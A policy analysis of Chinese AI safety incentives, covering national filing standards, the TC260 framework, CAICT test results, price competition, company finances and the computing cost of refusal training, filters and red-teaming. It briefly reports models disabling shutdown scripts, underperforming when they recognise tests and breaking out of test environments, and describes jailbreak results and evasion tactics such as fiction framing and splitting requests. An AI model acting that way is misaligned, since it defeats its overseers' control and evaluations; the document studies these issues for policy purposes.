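The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company could write questions about them under terrorism, national security or the category for other illegal content, but it doesn't have to. When the final versions of China's first national AI security standards came out in 2025, AI Safety in China noted that they still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

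The standard also doesn't measure how well a model resists attack. Companies must monitor user inputs for planted instructions and other malicious content, but an assessor checks this by reading the company's documents and logs. A company can include jailbreaks in its question banks, but it can pass with plain questions. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. According to ChinAI, she said they rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

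A 90% pass mark would be a weak standard for severe misuse anyway. One bad answer in ten may be tolerable for insults to national heroes, but not for usable instructions for making a weapon. If each attempt to get a dangerous answer had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$).

The standard also has no test of whether a model's refusals survive retraining by someone who has downloaded it. It defines a provider as someone offering a service through a chat window, an interface for developers or something similar. It does include rules for models that run on a user's phone or computer, such as pushing security updates when the device connects to the internet.

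Even so, filing makes companies build many of the tools a developer would use against severe misuse. They must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". They filter the rest, can use safety examples in post-training, screen user inputs and suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. A company that already does this for political content could extend it to dangerous virology for much less than it would cost to start from scratch, though it would still need a biologist to specify what to look for.

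We don't know how strictly regulators enforce these measures. The Georgetown University centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release models so quickly.

### The framework and the binding rules

Chinese officials know about frontier risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee prepared under the CAC's guidance, describes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their capabilities. It gives examples of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI could improve itself faster than people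 can foresee or control.

It is frank about open models too, acknowledging that people can strip out their safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy at once.

But the framework doesn't oblige developers to do anything, so a developer that never checks whether its model deceives evaluators breaks no rule in it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0, which was not binding, as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

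Version 3.0 does take some account of what a model can do, because it grades risks by how intelligent a system is as well as by where and how widely people use it. It recommends measures to match each grade. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary, says that there are five grades, and that China mainly regulates what an AI system does, while the debate in the US Congress centres on how powerful a model is. The Chinese approach gives more weight to whether a hospital or a power grid will use a model than the capability thresholds in Western safety frameworks do, so developers learn less from it about what to test before they publish the weights.

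The framework could still influence companies, because recommendations in China sometimes turn into requirements. The tests for filing, for example, began as a TC260 technical document. OhmyNews describes a similar path for version 3.0, from the framework to national standards, then to industry rules, then to companies' own procedures. The framework also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. OhmyNews reports that the plans include conditions for exempting participants from liability, which would give companies a reason to let officials see their tests.

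TC260 is already working on standards for agents. In spring 2026 it published a report covering 11 threats, including data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It proposed eight new standards and prioritised six for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A developer that expects these standards to become conditions for launching a product has a reason to start testing its agents now. It has less reason to start testing for biological risks, since the report mostly concerns everyday operational failures.

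The same issue describes how quickly binding rules can arrive when officials see a social problem. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI companions. The final rules came out in April 2026, took effect in July and banned companies from offering virtual partners to minors. For more general AI risks, the CAC has mostly relied on annual updates to the framework rather than rushing out new binding rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. AI Safety in China reported that a 2025 revision adding AI to existing law also created no new binding obligations for developers.

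One binding rule applies before a company has a product to launch. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies ordered companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualification. A committee could demand biological or cyber tests, or it could simply approve every project. The standards for what reviewers must check are still in preparation.

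### CAICT's tests

CAICT tests for some of what the filing rules omit. Its 2025 assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai covered errors, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. It tested whether the models would write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words.

The results for misuse were poor. When people without expertise asked for attack code, 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT rated two of the 15 models high-risk and warned that such models could enable large, automated cyberattacks. These figures, which AI Safety in China reported, show that a Chinese state body can measure cyber misuse and is willing to publish bad results for the country's best-known developers.

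CAICT scheduled its 2026 round for June and July, and companies register their own models for it. The programme covers the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to develop large models. According to ChinAI, CAICT recruits participants with the help of the China AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the domestic safety pledge.

A certificate from CAICT might help a company win a cautious customer, but the company can launch its chatbot without one. Companies face no penalty for not taking part, and bad results get little publicity, so the scheme mostly rewards companies that already expect to do well.

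CAICT's priorities give companies little reason to test for the worst outcomes. Its 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over a very advanced AI is a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term, though extremely severe. The ranking is defensible for an institute that must deal with current problems, and CAICT still recommends monitoring the risk and preparing for it. But the report doesn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. AI Safety in China described the omission as surprising because CAICT's president had publicly called those risks important.

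### Draft laws and export controls

A comprehensive AI law could turn some of these recommendations into duties, and three groups of Chinese legal scholars have each drafted one. The newest draft, which scholars at Nanjing University released in April 2026, is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations. It would ban some uses of AI, such as terrorism and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk category would include AI used in healthcare, courts and critical infrastructure, and systems that can spread material or mobilise people on a scale that could cause systemic harm.

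A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote an earlier draft. In a separate essay, Zhou argued that the central government should have the legal power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. That power would give companies a strong reason to test their models, because a developer that could not show its model was safe might lose its whole investment.

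For now these are proposals by academics. According to AI Safety in China, two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed a unified AI law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". A company deciding this year whether to hire biologists would be unwise to assume that a law will soon require it to.

The government's October 2026 proposal to ban exports of AI tools for cyberattack is more immediate. Publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, so a company would have good reason to test how well the model can hack before releasing it. AI Safety in China concluded that the controls would not end open-weight models, so most companies will probably keep releasing weights and will need a way to show that the ban does not cover a given model.

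The controls could also discourage honest testing. A high hacking score used to be good publicity, as it was for Z.ai, but may now be evidence that a model is illegal to export. A company could respond by removing dangerous abilities, testing less thoroughly or keeping its results private. The effect will depend on who does the testing and whether officials accept a company's own figures. The proposal also does not reward tests for biological risk.

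The government may go further. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but the government had not decided what to think about it.

### Do models fail where nobody tests them?

The main argument that Chinese developers lack incentive is that their models do well on what regulators test and badly on the rest. Lingua Sinica asks why China, which is so committed to regulating AI, trails the United States, which has little AI regulation, on such a basic safety problem. The simplest explanation is that Chinese regulators have mostly demanded other things from developers.

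The China Media Project asked DeepSeek's R1-0528 model in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The model named none and gave a stock answer about the government's work to protect the culture of every ethnic group. The testers reached it through an outside hosting company, so its evasion of this innocent question probably came from training, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Yet DeepSeek had not made the model robust against people who openly wanted help with crimes. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the model complied with almost every malicious request.

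Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at Asia Society who attended the 2026 World AI Conference, found that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with comparatively little attention to biological, chemical and similar misuse. He told Asia Society that loss of control over AI systems was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities and that developers already found the rules burdensome.

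Graylin's account is weak evidence on its own, because he doesn't name his contacts and companies everywhere complain about regulation, but it fits what others have observed. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in the Chinese industry focus mainly on practical matters such as filing requirements, content rules, copyright and American chip restrictions. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, was more hopeful. He thought the Chinese idea of safety was beginning to include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the change he described was mostly among researchers and officials.

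The best reply is that the pattern could equally come from a lack of skill, because blocking known political topics is easier than resisting a determined attacker. Political topics often come with recognisable names and phrases, and the national standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The developer also writes its own test questions and can fail one in ten of them and still pass. But someone trying to get help with a weapon can disguise the request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking parts or keep rephrasing it until something works.

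This reply weakens the comparison between R1-0528's two results. The China Media Project asked its Uyghur question plainly, whereas CAISI attacked the model. DeepSeek's later V4 Pro refused all of FAR.AI's plain requests, including those about weapons. The gap between R1-0528's results may therefore reflect the difference between plain questions and attacks rather than the difference between politics and weapons.

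Content controls also seem to fail when testers look beyond plain questions and final answers. In a joint test, CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 produced before answering. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, according to ChinAI. If companies can't control harmful content when their licence to operate may depend on it, incentives alone may not be enough to make a model robust.

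However, the filing tests don't measure how well a model resists attacks, whatever the subject. A skilled company with no reason to exceed the requirements would produce a model much like V4 Pro, and so would a company that tried hard but didn't know how to make its model safer. Trying the same jailbreaks on political and dangerous requests, in both Chinese and English, could help distinguish these explanations. If the model still refused the political requests but answered the dangerous ones, that would be hard to explain by a general lack of skill.

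The reply is least convincing for the failures that are easiest to prevent, such as V4 Pro's weakness to an old public jailbreak. It is strong for sophisticated attacks and for biology, where the contrast between politics and weapons doesn't settle whether developers lack know-how or incentive.

Regulation also can't be the whole explanation. GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks and refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even though the filing standard sets no pass mark for either, so Z.ai must have had some other reason to work on them. American companies did better than DeepSeek on jailbreaks despite having had little binding federal law to comply with. Chinese rules probably explain which safety problems developers work on first. To explain why they stop there, we also need to know whether customers, investors or others give them a reason to continue.

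## Price competition and the commercial case for safety

Chinese developers have competed fiercely on price since 2024. Low prices could leave little money for safety work, even at a company that knows how to do it. But customers can also reward a safer product, and two of the developers now answer to shareholders as well.

### The price war

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge separately for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). DeepSeek was among the first to cut prices, in early May 2024. That summer it listed its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens.

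ByteDance followed in mid-May, offering its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan ($0.11) per million tokens, which it claimed was 99% below the industry average for business users (Fortune, 2024). Tan Dai, who ran ByteDance's cloud business, said that heavy use improves a model and makes it much cheaper to run (TechNode, 2024).

On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens. Four hours later, Baidu made two of its lighter models free, KrASIA reported. Tencent then made its lightest model free and cut the price of its Hunyuan-Pro model by 70%. The speech-technology company iFlytek also made a light model free, but still charged 21 yuan per million tokens for its best one, according to Yicai's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*.

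By early 2026 some prices were rising. Z.ai put up new subscriptions to its coding service by at least 30% in February, citing a rapid increase in users, according to Li and Cash (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*. In April it charged 8–17% more for GLM-5.1 than for an older model, and its shares rose by nearly 19% at one point that day, according to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026). (Knowledge Atlas was Z.ai's English name at the time.)

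DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April 2026, offered a temporary 75% discount, and announced on 22 May that the discount would be permanent. But in August it raised prices sharply and began charging double in peak hours (weekday office hours in Beijing).

| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discount | 0.1 | 12 | 24 |
| After the May cut | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
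| From August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| From August, peak | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |

Cached input is text the service has recently processed and can reuse with little computation. The figures before August come from Digital Pakistan, relaying Reuters, and from Zhang's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. The 12 yuan figure is four times the discounted price. The August figures come from TechNode.

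DeepSeek's peak price for cached input rose twelvefold, which explains the 1,100% increase in the headline of Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* shows the price of output rising from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times. Anthropic charged $50 for its Fable 5 model, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

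Few people seem to have expected the rise. China AI Dispatch's *The Direction, Not the Floor* quoted the analyst Chon Tang, who saw the May cut as a sign that prices would keep falling. Less than three months later, V4-Pro's output cost more at peak times than it had before the discount.

But the price war isn't over. At the end of August, Mo and Baptista of Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices and racing to launch new models. Z.ai, which had roughly doubled its average price since January, launched GLM-5.3-Flash in August at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price.

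### What the accounts show

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now publish their finances. The table uses each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, with Z.ai's figures converted at the exchange rate in its announcement.

| First half of 2026, $ million | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Gross profit | 37 | 21 |
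| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
| Loss | 308 | 358 |

Z.ai and MiniMax are both growing fast and spending more than twice their revenue on research. Z.ai's revenue rose from 312 million yuan in 2024 to 724 million in 2025, while its loss grew from 3.0 billion yuan to 4.7 billion, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79 million and a loss of $1.87 billion. Most of that loss came from items outside the running of the business, such as changes in the value of its preferred shares. Without those items, the loss was $251 million.

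Neither company's summary of results gives a figure for safety spending. MiniMax attributes the rise in its research costs mainly to computing for training, and its business review and outlook don't mention model safety.

Z.ai's review of 2025 had no section on safety either, but its interim results have one. There, the company calls safety "not merely a compliance cost" and says that business customers rely on outside confirmation of its security disclosures when deciding whether to use its models. So Z.ai presents safety to investors mainly as a way to win customers.

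Much of the section is about GLM's skill at finding flaws in other people's software. Z.ai counts 2,436 flaws across 269 projects after initial screening. This work is useful, but it also advertises the cybersecurity service that Z.ai wants to sell. The section also describes some protection for the model itself: attacks by outside security teams, automated jailbreak tests, and restricted access to its most sensitive cyber abilities. It gives no test results, and its examples all concern cybersecurity, not biology.

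### How low margins could weaken safety

Filters are the clearest case, because the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. If a filter raises the cost of running a model by a share $f$, and the developer can't raise its price, its gross margin falls from $m$ to

$$m' = m - f(1 - m)$$

Anthropic's published filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model. The same increase would turn MiniMax's gross margin of 17.9% into a loss of 1.6%, and cut the margin on Z.ai's API business, which sells access to its models online, from 24.6% to 6.7%. This overstates the effect because it treats all of a company's costs as the cost of running models. A developer could also use a cheaper filter, and one that added 5% would leave MiniMax with a margin of 13.8%. But Z.ai's API business made roughly no gross profit in the first half of 2025, so even a cheap filter would have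 meant selling at a loss then.

Open weights probably weaken the commercial case for safety further. Other companies can host the same model without a filter and charge less, so a developer that adds one may lose customers to them.

Staff costs are a much weaker excuse. MiniMax paid its 568 employees $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, including shares, or about $121,000 each. Twenty safety specialists at that average would have cost it $2.4 million, less than 1% of what it spent on research. Experienced biologists might cost more, but MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, so it could easily have afforded a small team.

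Lack of time may be a bigger obstacle to safety testing than lack of money. Z.ai released six versions of its main model in about 11 months, roughly one every two months. A month of outside testing before each release would take up half that interval, unless testers could start on an unfinished version. Z.ai also put GLM-5.3-Flash on two public platforms under a false name before its official launch, and customers ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it within six days. A company that wants to learn from customers this early has a commercial reason not to wait for a long safety test.

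Refusals can also lose customers. Kristy Loke notes in Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference that defenders used GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face after an American model refused to help them. However, GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's test, so a model can help defenders without helping everyone who asks.

The low prices, losses and quick releases are well documented, but the claim that they lead to weaker safeguards is mostly an inference. A company that dropped a filter to save money would be unlikely to announce it. The closest evidence to direct testimony comes from people at the conference who told Alvin Wang Graylin of Asia Society that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They were arguing for access to American chips, so they had a reason to stress the point.

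### Do richer companies do better?

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that money is the main constraint. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for safety work with profits from shopping, games and advertising, but their models don't appear clearly safer than the start-ups'. Inferential Gap found no safety results in the launch documents of recent models from Tencent, ByteDance or the start-ups. The old ChatGPT trick worked on Alibaba's model, while Z.ai, with far less money, made the model that resisted every public hijacking attack.

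This test is weak because the most detailed outside evaluations have concentrated on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and there is little comparable data on Tencent or ByteDance. A rich parent company may also keep its AI division on a tight budget. Alibaba and ByteDance helped drive prices down in 2024, presumably because they wanted cloud customers and could afford to wait for profits. But a company that can pay for safety work and spends the money on winning customers instead lacks the incentive to do that work.

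DeepSeek is a better test of the price explanation. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. He thinks its valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. DeepSeek should therefore face less price pressure than Z.ai or MiniMax, yet its V4-Pro model answered almost every harmful request under FAR.AI's attacks. This suggests that low margins are unlikely to be the main reason for its weak safeguards.

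DeepSeek also seems to have based its prices more on its supply of chips than on its rivals' prices. When it launched V4-Pro, it blamed the high price on a shortage of advanced computing power. In August it said it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", and its cheaper off-peak rates encourage customers to move work to quieter times. A company desperate for customers would not usually set prices this way.

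DeepSeek may have been selling V4-Pro below cost in the summer, with no money left for filters. Outsiders can't check, because it doesn't publish accounts. But even its off-peak price for output is now 2.25 times the summer price, a much larger increase than it would need to cover the cost of filters like Anthropic's. If low prices were the obstacle, DeepSeek's safeguards should improve over the next few releases. If they don't, DeepSeek will have spent the extra money on something else, perhaps chips.

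DeepSeek may not stay free of commercial pressure. Caixin (2026) reported in May that the company was seeking its first outside funding, at a valuation of about $44 billion, and Rai reports that it has begun preparing for a stock-market listing. Its new investors will expect growth, and they may also worry more about a scandal than its founder has.

### Who might reward safety?

Graylin found that text models earn little in China and that Chinese laboratories get a growing share of their revenue from abroad. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. Foreign businesses can choose American models instead, so Chinese developers have good reason to fix whatever would put those customers off.

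Z.ai gets most of its revenue from developers and businesses that use its models online. Business customers have much more reason to worry about agent hijacking than about biological misuse, which fits GLM-5.2's uneven results.

Some customers don't seem to ask about safety. Z.ai says GLM-5.3-Flash became the most-used model on both test platforms within a week, while it was still anonymous. Its users didn't know which company had made it, so they can't have checked its safety record. They presumably chose it because it was cheap or good at the work.

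Governments have punished DeepSeek mostly over data handling and security, rather than weak safeguards in its models. Italy's privacy regulator blocked its chatbot in January 2025 over the handling of personal data, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later on security grounds. Such bans give a developer a reason to store data outside China or let customers run the model themselves. Better defences against jailbreaks would probably not get the bans lifted, because the bans are based on where the company is located and what happens to users' data.

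Stock-market listings could strengthen the commercial case for safety, since investors lose money when a company has a serious accident or loses access to a foreign market. So far the effect looks weak. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed on the same exchange, but only Z.ai included a section on safety in its results. Z.ai had already had public shareholders since January, so it may have added the section more because of its models' new cyber abilities than because of shareholder pressure.

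Beijing might also end the price war. Chinese officials call self-defeating competition "involution", and since 2024 have campaigned against it in industries such as solar panels and electric cars. At the 2026 conference, Graylin heard that Beijing was willing to push companies to compete less aggressively abroad, because their practices were alarming foreign firms. This was a signal about exports in general, not a rule on the price of AI models.

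Z.ai told investors in March that the market was moving away from "a blind price war", but it credited customers' willingness to pay for better models, not the government. Its price rises also give reason to doubt that a government limit on discounts would do much for safety. Z.ai says its average price has doubled this year and its cost per token has fallen by 80%, though its API margin for the first half suggests that much of this improvement came late or covered only some of its traffic. The investments it emphasises are better models, more training environments and domestic chips. A company that earned more from each customer would probably spend the money on the same things unless a customer or regulator asked for biological tests.

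## The case that scarce computing power is the constraint

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several people told Alvin Wang Graylin of Asia Society that American export controls were making Chinese models less safe. They said that the controls leave laboratories with too little computing power for testing, and that laboratories short of resources cut corners. They argued that if Washington prioritized safety, it would let China have more chips.

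Their claim is easier to check than most in this debate because we can roughly calculate how much computing power safety work uses and compare it with how much a developer uses to train a model.

### How short of chips are they?

The shortage is real and got worse late in 2026. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but in January it began considering sales of an older one, the H200, case by case. By May it had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Even then, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November several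 large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s without explanation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Beijing is responsible for some of this shortage. In November, about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Fudan University explains that the chips have to pass through the United States for testing, which raises Chinese fears of tampering, and that Beijing doesn't want to build important infrastructure on a supply it considers unstable. Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers.

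Chinese companies have got better chips by renting them in foreign data centres or buying smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such rentals. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

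Huawei's chips are the main domestic alternative. Engineers at the Shanghai conference described them as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system, which helps with training but does much less to reduce the cost of answering customers' queries. Asia Society reports that Z.ai has nevertheless trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips.

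The November rule came too late to explain any of the poor test results so far. Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad when they trained the tested models. In July, Graylin called the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". A recent study found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. So at least some of these developers had enough good hardware to train models near the frontier. Whether they had enough computing power left for safety work depends on how much that work requires.

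### What safety work costs in computing

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes very little computing power. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the computing used in each stage of training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | 4.3% |
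| All post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% |

The 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training amount to about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Only part of that time can have gone to teaching V3 to refuse requests, because post-training also taught it to follow instructions and reason. Doubling the whole stage just to improve safety would have cost DeepSeek another $10,000, at the V3 report's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

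The 5,000 hours exclude earlier research, failed experiments and the training of a model from DeepSeek's R1 series, whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. Post-training has also grown much larger since V3 came out in 2024. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI who writes for ChinaTalk, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Most of the growth has probably gone into making models better at reasoning, coding and using tools. The 0.2% is therefore a poor guide to how much computing post-training needs today, but it is probably still a fair guide to how little basic refusal training needs.

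Filters use computing power for as long as a model is in service. Anthropic's first published design added 23.7% overhead, so a developer that needed 10,000 chips to serve its customers would have needed another 2,370 to run the filter. A company that can't buy chips at any reasonable price has a good reason not to run one.

But the computing power required has since fallen a long way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design. A very small program called a probe reads the calculations the model already makes as it writes, so it needs almost no extra computing power. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier checks it too, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on one of Anthropic's models, the probe flagged only about 5.5% of real traffic.

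The new system needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters. This is a share of the old filter's cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the old filter added 23.7%, the new one adds

$$0.237 \times 0.035 \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8%. The developer with 10,000 chips would now need about 80 more. (The figure is rough, because Anthropic made the comparison with a later version of the old design, guarding a different model.) A filter this cheap would barely change even MiniMax's thin margin.

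Since Anthropic published the design in January 2026, a shortage of chips has been a weak excuse for having no filter. A laboratory would still have to train a probe on its own model, collect examples of harmful exchanges and find a good small model to use as the classifier. A laboratory that hadn't learned to do this might sincerely say that filters use too many chips, when it actually lacks the know-how to build one that needs few.

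The cost of testing depends mainly on how much text the model has to process. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard approximation that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token. The GPU-hours for a test are then

$$G = \frac{2NT}{3600\,s}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in use, $T$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is the number of operations a chip performs per second. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The estimates below assume that a chip manages $10^{14}$ operations per second, about a tenth of its maximum speed.

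Suppose a laboratory runs a million automated jailbreak attempts, each using 5,000 tokens, including those used by one model to write the attacks and another to judge the answers. If both models are about as large as V3, the test takes about 1,000 GPU-hours. This is a big test, since the people Anthropic paid to attack its new filter made only about 198,000 attempts. Those took an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly one person's working year. For that kind of testing, skilled people are a bigger constraint than chips.

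Long agent evaluations need more computing power, because an agent may work for hours on one task. If the laboratory runs 200 tasks ten times each, and the model processes 50 million new tokens per run, the evaluation takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, four times as much as all of V3's post-training. Some tests also require the developer to retrain a version of the model not to refuse, which takes a little more.

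Removing dangerous material from the training text could take even more computing power. A small classifier with a billion parameters would need about 80,000 GPU-hours to process all 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's main training text, though a simple keyword search could rule out most of the text first.

| Task | Rough computing cost | Could scarcity explain why a developer skips it? |
|---|---|---|
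| Refusal training | Under 0.2% of V3's training | No |
| Automated attack testing | 0.04% of V3's training | No |
| Long agent evaluations | 0.7% of V3's training | Partly, at a small laboratory |
| Filtering the training text | Up to 3% of V3's training | Partly |
| Filters, Anthropic's first design | 23.7% on top of running the model | Yes |
| Filters, Anthropic's later design | About 0.8% on top of running the model | Hardly |

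The estimates for testing and filtering the text could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the agent evaluations cost ten times as much, they would take 7% of V3's training budget, and a start-up might well decide it couldn't afford them. Automated attack testing would still take less than 0.4%. Model size doesn't affect these shares much, because a larger model costs more to train as well as to test.

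Scarce computing power therefore can't explain the most basic failures. Before releasing V4 Pro, DeepSeek could have tested it on a few hundred requests using a jailbreak already circulating for its previous model, which would have taken one server less than an hour. Publishing the result would have required no chips. A chip shortage also doesn't explain a lack of biological tests, because the main expense there is hiring biologists.

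Moonshot is one of the small laboratories most exposed to the controls. It still chose to filter the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though filtering is one of the more compute-intensive tasks on the list.

### Engineers' time and the value of a chip-hour

A chip shortage takes up engineers' time as well as limiting computing power. Engineers have to adapt their models to Huawei's chips and software, and Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories count this lost time among the effects of scarcity. They have few engineers to spare. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. She adds that researchers in China are less free to try new ideas because computing is short. Safety research depends on such experiments, and a laboratory that rations chips is likely to refuse the speculative ones first. Over several years, this could leave its staff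 with less practical know-how.

This is the most convincing version of the argument, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. And the engineers who make a model run well on unfamiliar chips mostly aren't the people who would design a test for biological misuse. But in a company of a few hundred people, the same managers decide what everyone works on, and a difficult move to new hardware can take up most of their attention for months.

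The other part of the argument is that every chip-hour spent on tests is an hour not spent on making the model more capable. This is true, but it is also true at OpenAI. A developer will run a test if

$$v > \lambda h$$

where $v$ is what the test is worth to the developer, $h$ is the number of chip-hours it takes, and $\lambda$ is what the developer could gain by using one chip-hour for something else. A shortage raises $\lambda$. The test only gets dropped, though, if $v$ was fairly small to begin with.

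The million jailbreak attempts need about 1,000 chip-hours. If a laboratory desperate for chips values each hour at $20, ten times the rent assumed for V3, the test costs it $20,000, which is trivial compared with MiniMax's research budget. If a company of that size skips the test because chips are short, it has decided that knowing how easily people can misuse its model is worth less than $20,000, and that decision reflects its priorities at least as much as its supply of chips.

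Tests also don't have to compete with training for the best hardware. Most only involve running a finished or nearly finished model, and a slower chip gives much the same answers. In Asia Society's account of the conference, Paul Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move this kind of work to Huawei's chips first and keep their main training runs on Nvidia's for as long as they can. DeepSeek's lower off-peak prices suggest it has chips to spare at night, when it could run its attack tests.

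### Would more chips make the models safer?

If scarce computing power is the main constraint, safety work should increase when supply improves. Supply improved a little in August 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s. ByteDance's Seed unit set up its alignment department in October, with a promise of ample computing power, and Tencent promised its safety report on Hy4 in November.

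The order of events fits the claim, but this is weak evidence. Ten thousand chips is not many for a company the size of ByteDance. Two other events in the same few months could each have persuaded ByteDance to act without new chips. Agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July, and Beijing published a new framework in September that emphasized loss of control. Meta and xAI, which can buy all the chips they can pay for, still broke promises they made at Seoul, so plentiful computing power doesn't guarantee good safety practice.

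Giving every developer more chips might not even make an hour of chip time less valuable to them. If Moonshot's supply doubled, its competitors' supply would probably grow too, and each company would be under pressure to use the extra chips to build a better model. The result could be more capable models with much the same safeguards, which would be more dangerous than the models they replaced.

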